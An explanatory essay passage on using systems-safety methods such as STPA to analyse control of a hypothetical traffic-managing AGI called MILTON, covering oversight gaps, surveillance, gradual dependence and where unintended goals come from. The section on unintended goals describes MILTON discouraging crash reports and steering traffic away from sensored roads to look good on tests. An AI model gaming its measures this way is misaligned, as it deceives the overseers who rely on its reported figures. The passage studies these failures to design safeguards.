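People could lose control of an AGI even if it were no cleverer than its analysts. The methods are strong in such cases because the failures lie in human institutions that researchers can observe today. For a similar reason, Stix and colleagues focused on where people deploy an AI and what they allow it to do, rather than on its capabilities and tendencies, which researchers do not yet understand well. They argue that even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, ordinary malfunctions might still occasionally occur.

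Poor feedback and weak oversight are the clearest cases, as shown by the controllers' peripheral place in the road study's networks. A transport department could correct both before buying anything, and this would make it safer even if MILTON turned out to be a fairly ordinary program.

The methods also cover public trust, which a purely technical analysis would probably leave out. McLean and colleagues point out that MILTON could not meet its goals without widespread monitoring of roads and road users, and question how much surveillance society would accept. They also argue that a system that takes over a social function should meet the social requirements attached to it. For example, a human official who closes a road has to explain the decision to the people who live there, so MILTON should have to as well.

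Institutional gaps appear most clearly in STPA, because analysts have to ask who sets each safety constraint. Barrett and colleagues describe governments, companies and civil society that agree AI needs some limits but disagree on which ones. They refer to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining ranked preferences over three or more options can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions at once. The theorem is not a good predictor of whether governments will reach agreement, because negotiators trade concessions and accept imperfect compromises. But the gap is real, and it is useful for an analyst to identify a constraint that no institution will set.

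The methods may be best suited to analysing gradual dependence. A city that has let an AGI run its roads for ten years may be unable to suspend it without stopping ambulances and food deliveries. Companies may depend on the income, and politicians may have staked their careers on the system. This can happen even if the AGI has no bad goal. Analysts can find such dependence by asking, for every command in a control structure, whether the consequences of using it would now deter the people who hold it.

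### Where unintended goals come from

The methods do not explain why an AI would have goals its makers did not intend, so that explanation has to come from research on training. Barrett and colleagues include two possibilities in their list of causes but do not try to solve either. In outer misalignment, developers reward something slightly different from what they want. For example, if they trained MILTON to reduce reported crashes, it might learn to discourage people from reporting them. In inner misalignment, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward. MILTON might learn to keep traffic away from roads with crash sensors, and it would appear to perform very well on test roads because they all have sensors.

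An STPA analyst can record both cases as a false belief among the controllers that MILTON's goal is to reduce crashes. The analyst can also recommend safeguards that do not depend on that belief, such as comparing MILTON's figures with hospital admissions. But the analyst cannot learn from a control structure or a network how often training produces such goals, whether they become more common as systems grow more capable, or which changes to training would prevent them.

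Examining the AI directly is also largely a task for its developers. Barrett and colleagues study the operation phase, and they think that tests for deception and interpretability research, which tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, fit better in the development phase. Traffic controllers could not do this work themselves, but they would need its results, because how much independent checking MILTON requires depends on how likely it is to have learned the wrong goal.
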